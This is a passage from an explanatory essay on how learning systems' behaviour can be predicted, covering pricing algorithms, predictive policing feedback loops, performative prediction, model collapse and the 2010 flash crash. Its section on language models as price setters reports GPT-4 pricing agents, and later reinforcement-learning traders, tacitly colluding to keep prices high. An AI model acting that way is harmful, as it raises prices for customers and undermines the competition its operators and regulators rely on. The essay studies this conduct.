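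Simple arithmetic supports them. If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods last 97 years, and even Frick's 50,000 last almost six. With δ at 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.6% of its value, so a firm that discounts profits at this rate would not run costly experiments for hundreds of thousands of periods to reach higher profits.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Profits in their simulations began to rise long before the programs settled, and firms could train their software in a simulated market before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired programs that had each learned with a different partner. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which is still likely to mean tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues found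 in 2022 that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs into a market different from the one they had trained in.

Den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulations force competitors to use the same algorithm. Real firms choose their software, and they would switch if another program earned more against a Q-learner. Frick accepts that this choice is itself a game and studies only what happens once both firms have chosen learning programs.

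Whether the outcome counts as collusion depends on the definition. Many economists follow Joseph Harrington, who reserves the word for strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting. The forced price cuts are good evidence that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners meet this definition. The firms on Chica and colleagues' lucky path do not, since they keep prices high only because they have never tried anything else. Customers pay the same in both cases, but a regulator who tested the software with a forced price cut would detect only the Q-learners' collusion.

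In contrast to the folk-theorem result, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, proves that mean-based algorithms converge to prices close to the competitive equilibrium in some markets. These algorithms almost never choose an action whose average past reward is clearly lower than another's. The proof applies when all firms have the same costs, choose from a list of prices, and face either linear demand or customers who all buy from the cheapest seller.

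The reason is easiest to see when everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Against almost any mix of rival prices, the highest price in use earns less on average than a slightly lower one, which wins more customers. The programs therefore nearly stop choosing the highest price. The next price down is then the highest in use, and the process repeats until prices are close to cost.

In Bichler and colleagues' simulations of other common algorithms, prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain methods, chiefly upper confidence bound. Prices became competitive when sellers used different algorithms. The researchers also note that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning. However, the algorithms in their study do not base their prices on what rivals charged last time, so they cannot learn to respond to a price cut. Q-learners without memory also priced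 almost competitively in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, so the two sets of results are compatible. Predicting prices therefore depends on knowing which kind of program firms use, which they seldom disclose.

### Different outcomes behind one average

Even when every firm's program is known, the same specification can lead to very different markets. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated a simulation by Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which two Q-learners take turns to choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. The average profit over 1,000 runs was 0.109 per firm, between the competitive benchmark of 0.061 and the monopoly profit of 0.125. That average combined four kinds of outcome:

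| Long-run outcome | Share of runs | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1/2 | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |
| Prices fall step by step, then jump back up | 29.5% | 0.094 |

The runs differed only in their random numbers, and the algorithms' early experiments with prices determined which outcome each pair reached. An average over many runs is therefore a poor forecast for a single market, whose customers experience only one run. Klein also found that prices cycled more often when the algorithms had more prices to choose from.

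Siegieda also gave the two programs different amounts of memory and concluded that this stabilises collusion. When one program remembered two periods instead of one, the share of runs at the monopoly price doubled to 51%. But when one program remembered nothing, 74% of runs settled at a stable price of 1/6, barely above the competitive level, and profits were only 0.069.

### German petrol stations

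The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. As Frick summarises it, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, and did not change significantly when only one of them did. The increase built up over about two years. Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, although they should have if the software had simply estimated demand better.

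The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. They also could not see what the software was or whether it learned. Brown and MacKay have shown that simple fixed rules for reacting to a rival's price can raise prices without any learning. The timing also makes the result hard to explain by Q-learning. Prices changed about once an hour, so two years contain fewer than 18,000 periods, far fewer than the simulated programs need. Byrne and de Roos report that human petrol retailers have taken a similar time to learn to coordinate, so people may have played a part in Germany as well.

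### Language models as price setters

Language models start with extensive knowledge about business, so they need far less trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market like that of Calvano and colleagues. In each period the model received recent prices and profits, along with its own notes from earlier periods, and chose a new price. Pairs of these sellers reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. The researchers had instructed them to maximise long-run profit and had not mentioned collusion.

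Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions reminded the model that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models' plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and the researchers' tests suggested that this concern helped keep prices high.

At one price change an hour, 300 periods last less than two weeks, so the objection about timescales is weak here. The objection that both sellers use the same software still applies to the main experiments. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models may price at different levels. In one respect, a language model's pricing is harder to predict from its specification than Q-learning's. Q-learning's update formula and 3,375 table entries fit on a few pages, whereas a language model's pricing depends on billions of weights and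 on the exact wording of its instructions.

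## Predictive policing: an algorithm that changes its own data

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces send patrols there. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records go into the next forecast, so the program influences the data it later learns from.

PredPol, one of the best-known programs, divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet. It forecasts the rate of crime in each square at time *t* as μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)), where μ is the square's background rate and each past incident, at time *t*ᵢ, adds an amount that fades exponentially. The developers borrowed the formula from models of earthquake aftershocks. The formula is public, but it applies to recorded incidents and has no term for how they came to be recorded.

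### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model the loop as an urn of coloured balls, which represents the crime database. Each morning a police officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to district A if it was red or district B if it was black. If the officer finds an incident there, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

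Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the two districts have equal crime rates. Days without an incident leave the urn unchanged. The first incident is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next incident is in A with probability 2/3. If the second is also in A, the probability rises to 3/4. The chance that the first three incidents are all in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be if the officer tossed a coin each morning.

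After *n* incidents, every possible split between the districts is equally likely. Any sequence with *k* incidents in A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order, and *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) sequences give that split. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1). After 100 incidents, 50 in each district is no more likely than 100 in A and none in B. The share of patrols settles because each new ball matters less than the last, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Averaged over many such cities, A's share is exactly one half, but that average is of little use for predicting the share in any one city.

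When the record contains more past incidents, the final split of patrols depends less on chance. Ensign and colleagues considered two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. If the districts had equal crime rates from then on, the first would still end up with about 62% of patrols, give or take three percentage points, so any bias in the original records would become permanent.

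The result is more extreme when the rates differ even slightly. If a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%. Each colour grows in proportion to the number of balls it already has, and the growth rate for B's colour is a tenth higher.

The theorem does not give a timescale, but the comparison with interest does. From one ball of each colour, B has roughly *n*^1.1 balls by the time A has *n*, so B's lead is a factor of *n*^0.1. For B to get nine patrols in ten, *n* must reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which would take a single officer nearly 900 million years. The runaway is much faster if the rates are further apart. It is also much faster if old records expire, because each new ball has more weight in a smaller urn. Simulations used estimated drug use in the two Oakland districts and gave each ball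 a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols went to the first district, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run. The reports cut the error from 43 percentage points to three in this case, but Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove it entirely.

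### Discounting what frequent patrols find

The urn goes wrong because it counts incidents without adjusting for the number of patrols. If *x* is the share of patrols that go to A, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is *x* times A's crime rate, and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *x*) times B's. The corrected urn adds a ball for an incident found in A only with probability 1 − *x*, and for one found in B only with probability *x*. Both chances then include the same factor, *x*(1 − *x*), so balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates.

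| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents found, if both rates are 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Proportion kept | 10% | 90% |
| Average number added to the urn | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the 10% and 11% example, B's share now settles at 11/21, or 52.4%. The method discards most of the data, but one can instead keep every incident and divide it by the probability of a patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol, without changing the program. In their simulations, its forecasts then fluctuated around the correct ratio with a good deal of noise.

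Ensign and colleagues can work all this out on paper because they assume they know how the environment responds. In their model, a visit finds an incident with a fixed probability, however often officers have come before. If officers search twice as hard in a district that the program has flagged, the correction will still leave that district with twice the records it should have. The correction also treats residents' reports as accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

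### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland figures come from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose article *To predict and serve?* (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crimes. They needed an estimate of drug use that did not depend on the police, so they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demography. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. (Lum and Isaac later explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that their data were a version of the police department's crime reports.)

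Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. They then assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the gap between the forecasts for targeted and other areas widened steadily. This shows that the loop works as described if patrols have such an effect, but Lum and Isaac did not measure the effect.

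*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a field experiment. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 target squares. The algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst drew it on the others. The officers did not know which of the two had drawn it.

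The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (*p* = 0.70). Within the target squares, arrests and recorded crime were both roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%.

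These results do not contradict the Oakland simulation. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's targets with an estimate of where the offences took place. The trial compared the algorithm with an analyst, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether arrests in general were biased. They also studied burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, while drug offences mostly enter the records when police find them.

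The design also hid any feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random in the same divisions, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Measuring the loop would require running the algorithm in some places and not in others for a long time, then comparing where the patrols ended up.

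### What patrols do to crime and to records

In the urn model, patrols affect only what the police record. Real patrols may also prevent crime, which reduces the number of crimes recorded. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, estimated the effect of patrols in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added burglary of homes and businesses to the crimes that PredPol forecast, which moved some of the target squares. The software kept calculating the old targets in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers were told to patrol with similar squares they would have been told to patrol without the change.

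Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target squares, and there was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents. A patrol can therefore lower one count and raise another, and Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the program forecasts. Jabri also found that patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crimes and traffic incidents. For violent crimes, the disparity widened because arrests of white people fell.

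Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in the city from January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of an older method that maps where crimes have recently clustered, in eight settings with different numbers of officers, types of crime and assumptions about reporting. PredPol detected the most crime in seven settings and gave the smallest average gap between the patrol shares of black and white neighbourhoods in five. But with PredPol, inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings, compared with six settings for one version of the older method and three for the other.

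The direction of the drift depended on the data. PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards black neighbourhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault, but in most settings they shifted towards white ones when it used all crimes. The drift could also pause or reverse when the pattern of real crime changed, which cannot happen in an urn with fixed rates. However, the simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes and ignores deterrence, the effect that Jabri measured.

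### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* noted that only six of 161 studies of predictive policing met the highest standard of evidence. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker suggested that an independent body weigh the costs and benefits of such tools before police use them widely. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities simulate a system on local data before using it. Their results support this, since changing the crime type was enough to reverse the drift.

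Some governments are adding more kinds of data. In August 2025 the British government announced an AI crime map, with £4 million in initial funding and a prototype scheduled for April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition announces predictive policing prototype*, the map will combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. The Los Angeles results are weak evidence about such a system, because they come from a program that used only the place and time of reported crimes. Brantingham and colleagues warned that pessimism might be warranted if forecasts used personal information.

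404 Media reported in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime (summarised on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page). If the outcomes of those stops go back into the analysis, it will have the same problem as the urn, because nobody records what a search of the other drivers would have found. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

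### Performative prediction

Many other forecasts affect what they forecast. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. Its central idea is the distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data that would result from using it. Ordinary machine learning theory is the special case in which the data are the same whichever model is used.

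Suppose a program forecasts that officers will record *f* incidents in a district next month, and the average number they then record is *a* + *b* × *f*. If a high forecast brings patrols that find more crime, *b* is positive. If the patrols mainly deter crime, *b* is negative. Each month the developers retrain the program, so that the new forecast equals the latest average. With *a* = 10 and a first forecast of 10, this gives:

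| *b* | Successive forecasts | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grows without limit |

The forecast that reproduces itself is *a*/(1 − *b*). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by *b*, so the forecasts settle there if *b* is between −1 and 1. Otherwise they don't settle, unless they start at exactly that value. A settled forecast is correct on average, so a test of its accuracy would reveal no problem. But in the first row, police recorded half of the 20 incidents only because the forecast led them to send officers who found them.

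Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many adjustable numbers. They call the map from model to data ε-sensitive if changing the model by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times as much. The number γ measures how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes. Repeated retraining converges to a single model if ε is less than γ/β. For squared error in the example above, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition is again that *b* lies between −1 and 1. If any of the assumptions is dropped, retraining may not converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

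Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model has a smaller loss when each is judged on the data it produces. The two can differ, as a simplified version of their example shows. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 + θ that a coin will land heads, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which equals the true probability. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Its squared error is slightly smaller because the higher forecast makes heads more likely, and the outcome is then easier to predict.

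An optimal model can thus achieve a lower loss by making the world more predictable, which may not be good for the people in it. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is sharply curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have the largest loss of any model, even when the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly.

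### A response that rises and then falls

Patrols may both find crime and deter it. In a simple model, the forecast *f* ranges from 0 to 1 and the police send patrols in proportion to it. If the patrols prevent a share *f* of crimes and find a share of the rest that is also proportional to *f*, recorded crime is *rf*(1 − *f*) in suitable units, where *r* depends on how good officers are at finding crime. Recorded crime is low when there are hardly any patrols or when patrols prevent nearly all crime, and highest in between.

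Retraining then replaces *f* with *rf*(1 − *f*). If *r* is 2, the forecasts settle at 0.5. If *r* is 3.2, they eventually alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80. If *r* is 4, the formula is the logistic map that Stein and Raidl use as an example, and the forecasts are chaotic. No part of the program is random, and the crime that would occur without patrols never changes.

This example is constructed, and there seems to be no evidence that real police forecasts have behaved this way. One reason may be that programs often train on a year or so of records, so each new month moves the forecast only part of the way toward the value that month's records alone would give. If the forecast moves halfway each time, the forecasts for *r* = 4 settle at 0.75. Smaller steps also stop the alternation when *b* is −1, but they only slow the growth when *b* is 1.2.

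### Estimating the response

These calculations require the distribution map, which is not part of the program's specification. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that researchers usually assume the map is unknown. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes estimating the map first, then choosing the model that would do best if the estimate were correct.

For a straight-line response, trying two different forecasts is enough in principle to estimate the response, given plenty of data. But two points can mislead if the response has a hump. When *r* is 4, forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 both lead to recorded crime of 0.75. Someone who fitted a straight line through those points would find it flat and conclude that forecasts have no effect and that retraining settles at once.

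Jabri's study shows that the direction and approximate average size of the response can be estimated from real data. It does not give the shape of the curve at patrol levels that the police never tried. The theory also assumes that the map is fixed, so that the same model always produces the same data. In a city, offenders may learn where patrols go, and police tactics change, so an estimate from 2019 may be wrong a few years later.

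### Language models trained on their own output

Language models also alter their future training data, because people publish what the models write and developers collect text from the web. Suppose a phrase makes up a share *p* of human writing, human writing makes up a share *h* of the training data, and the phrase is *k* times as common in each model's output as in its training data. Each generation then changes the phrase's share of the data from *x* to *hp* + (1 − *h*)*kx*. This is the straight-line response again, with *a* = *hp* and *b* = (1 − *h*)*k*. If half the data are human and *k* is 1.5, the phrase's share settles at twice its share of human writing. If *k* is 2 instead, *b* is 1, and the phrase keeps spreading until it is so common that *k* must fall.

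Rare words can also disappear by chance. If each new model learned word frequencies only from 1,000 words generated by the previous one, a word with a frequency of one in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of being missed, and once missed, it could never return. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content first, and called this model collapse.

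Their result depends on new text largely replacing the old. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stayed limited if developers kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. Similarly, the urn never loses a colour unless old balls expire, and a large starting stock keeps the shares close to their original values. Developers also filter generated text, for example by keeping only computer programs that pass a test. The filter adds information that did not come from the model, so neither formula predicts the effect of training on the filtered text.

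## Automated trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash of 6 May 2010, even though they have spent years studying futures exchange records that show every order and trade to the millisecond.

### Order books and the half-hour of the crash

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which traders are offering to buy or sell. farmdoc daily (2015), a University of Illinois newsletter, gives an example in which buyers want 35 contracts at 100.00 and the next-best bid is 99.99. Someone who sells 36 contracts at once gets 100.00 for the first 35 and 99.99 for the last. When the book holds few buy orders, which traders call low liquidity, the same sale pushes the price down further.

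Market makers offer to buy and sell throughout the day and try to keep their holdings small. High-frequency traders use programs that trade within milliseconds or microseconds, though the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) notes that the term has no legal definition. Many high-frequency traders act much like market makers.

The crash began in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account in *The Flash Crash*, a *Journal of Finance* article. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) add details about share prices in a separate paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*.

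| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:28 | Share indices fall 5–6%, to 9–10% below their opening level |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
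| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture shares fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, though no economic news explained such moves.

### The sell program

The US regulators of futures and shares, the CFTC and the SEC, published their explanation in September 2010. Prices had been volatile all day and buy orders were thinning out. The fund company Waddell & Reed then began selling futures to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

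This rule creates a feedback loop, because volume also rises when other traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose unrelated trading is 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, including the program's own sale. Sales of *S* contracts in one minute lead to sales of 0.09 × (20,000 + *nS*) in the next. This is the straight-line response from the crime forecasts, with *b* = 0.09*n*. Sales settle at about 1,980 a minute if *n* is 1, and at about 3,910 if *n* is 6. If *n* is 12, they keep growing until the program has sold everything or buyers run out.

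The figures are invented, but the official report did find contracts circulating in this way. In 14 seconds just before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

The exchange objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The same company had sold 75,000 contracts within the previous year without causing a crash. It spent more than five hours on that earlier sale and used methods that took account of price and time, so the speed of the 6 May sale may have mattered more than its size.

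### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and their colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, they selected those that traded often but held little. They classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others, nearly 200, as market makers. They measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and tested whether this relationship differed during the crash.

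The market makers' trading behaviour changed, but the researchers found no significant change in that of the high-frequency traders as prices fell. Thirteen minutes of data can't prove that nothing changed. But someone who had studied the high-frequency traders over the previous three days could apparently have described their behaviour during the crash fairly well without foreseeing the crash itself.

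The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb a sell order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price dropped further. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, so share prices fell too.

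These results fit the official account. But the data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show the effect of cancelled orders.

### The spoofing prosecution

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. He was charged with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, at least three or four price levels above the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved.

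According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book on 6 May. The program modified them more than 81,000 times that day, and they disappeared at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to one year of home detention.

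The plea establishes what Sarao did, but not whether it caused the crash. The CFTC (2015) alleged that the program ran on more than 400 trading days over five years, and only one of those days had a crash like this. The orders were also gone before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole order book and found that imbalances so far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and think the sell program, in an already unsettled market, is a sufficient explanation. But they concede that some programs may have monitored those distant orders and driven other traders out of the market, a possibility nobody can now disprove.

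They also found a possible cause that the regulators had not considered. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered straight afterwards. The delay may have led traders to withdraw because the prices they saw made no sense, or it may have been just a symptom of frantic trading. The five-second pause came at almost the same moment as the labels, so it is unclear from the timing which of them helped to end the crash.

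### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers can see from the records what each account did. To find the cause, they would also need to know what the other programs would have done without the sell program, the spoof orders or the late reports. With every firm's code, settings and incoming data, they could replay the afternoon many times, remove one factor at a time and count how often prices still crashed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the programs and cannot reproduce the human traders' decisions.

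Order records that identify each account could provide weaker evidence. If the late reports mattered, programs that relied on them should have withdrawn before programs with a direct connection to the exchanges. If the spoofing mattered, programs that read the distant parts of the book should have reduced their buying while Sarao's orders were there. Heavy trading in a nervous market is not enough to cause a crash, because on 9 August 2011 the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day, and prices between 2:15 and 3:15 followed much the same course as on 6 May, but without the crash.

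Reading a single firm's code beforehand would have revealed even less. The sell program had no price limit, and a careful engineer might have objected to that, but the same program could have done little harm in a market with plenty of buyers. A cap on holdings is sensible for any one trading firm. The danger came from an order much larger than all the caps combined, at a time when few others wanted to buy. No firm's code contained the other firms' caps or the state of the order book. In Nautilus, Rahwan and Cebrian use trading programs as an example of such interaction between programs. None of the explanations for the crash requires a program that learns.

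### Price jumps faster than people can react

*Machine behaviour* supports its claim about unpredictability with a 2013 study of much smaller events. In an earlier version of that study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted a crash whenever, in under 1.5 seconds, a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%. They defined spikes the same way, but for rising prices. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least 12 per trading day, some of which lasted only 25 milliseconds.

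The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. The power law stopped fitting well when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate. Johnson and colleagues therefore infer that people influence prices above these thresholds, and that below them machines trade only with one another.

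The model has *N* traders who see the last *m* price movements. Each trader has a few strategies for turning this history into a decision to buy or sell, and uses whichever has recently done best. The model has 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If traders outnumber strategies, many of them use the same one and buy or sell together, so typical price moves grow in proportion to *N*. When there are more strategies than traders, the decisions largely cancel out and typical moves grow only in proportion to √*N*.

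If 160 traders remember three movements and each has two of the 16 strategies available, the formulas give a typical move of between 23 and 33 units. If they remember nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies and a typical move is about 12 units. The argument is that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have short memories and many of them use the same strategies.

The thresholds are weak evidence for this, because a price move can be much faster than the decision that caused it. A person can think for an hour about a large sell order that then runs through ten price levels in 25 milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large order.

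*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes mini flash crashes to market rules. US shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each. An intermarket sweep order can therefore trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better prices remain available on another.

Henrichs and colleagues searched 100 heavily traded shares for events of the same kind and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps involved little trading. This suggests that a brief shortage of orders caused the jumps, rather than programs reacting to one another, and a person could trigger such a jump as easily as a machine. The researchers do not rule out other mechanisms.

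Their data also show that a raw count can mislead. On 28 January 2021 they counted 444 events in American Airlines shares alone, roughly 30% of the year's total. This was during a short squeeze, when rising prices force people who have bet on a fall to buy. Johnson and colleagues accepted that other explanations might fit their own data, and that deciding between them might require knowing who the traders were.

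### Pauses, simulations and warnings

An exchange can limit a crash without knowing why prices are falling. The five-second pause on 6 May came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after an extreme price move. This one applied when a chain of automatic orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders but no trades took place, so buyers had time to return.

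The rule that paused trading covered only the futures market. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in these shares, but orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. More than three minutes after the futures pause, Accenture's share price fell to one cent.

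FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a proposal to keep trades in each share within a band around its recent prices. US exchanges adopted such bands in 2013. These circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares the funds held were not trading.

Agent-based models, which simulate many traders who follow simple rules, can show how often extreme moves occur. In a 1999 model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, traders switch between following trends and buying shares that look cheap. Large price moves occur about as often in the simulation as in real markets, and in both they come in clusters. A second run with different random numbers produces large moves about as often, but at different times.

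Researchers can also use such models to run experiments that are impossible in a real market. In *Why Did the Stock Market Crash in 2010*, a simulated institution starts a large sell program when prices are down 2.63%, and a crash follows. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the probability of a crash varies with the number of fast traders who use up the available orders relative to the number of slower traders who buy on value. The results depend on the rules the modellers chose, and different rules may produce equally realistic crashes.

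The physicist Didier Sornette is more optimistic about forecasting. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that large crashes follow periods in which rising prices attract more buyers and borrowing, and he reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and several falls in Chinese shares. His record is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. He also looks for bubbles that build up over a long time, so his method would not have predicted the minute when buy orders ran out on 6 May.

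Programs that learn could add new risks. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in 2025 that reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market learned to hold back from competing, much as the pricing programs did, and that this made prices less informative. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely, and that many firms might come to rely on the same few AI models. In Johnson and colleagues' model, that reliance would lead more traders to use each strategy, and so cause larger price moves.

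## Neural network training: what can be calculated in advance

Researchers who train a neural network have the code, the data and every intermediate result, so they can repeat the training with any detail changed, as often as their computing budget allows. Investigators of the 2010 crash had no way to rerun the afternoon with one program removed. Training also provides the best evidence that people can predict a learning system's behaviour, sometimes with a formula and sometimes from much smaller training runs.

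### Gradient descent

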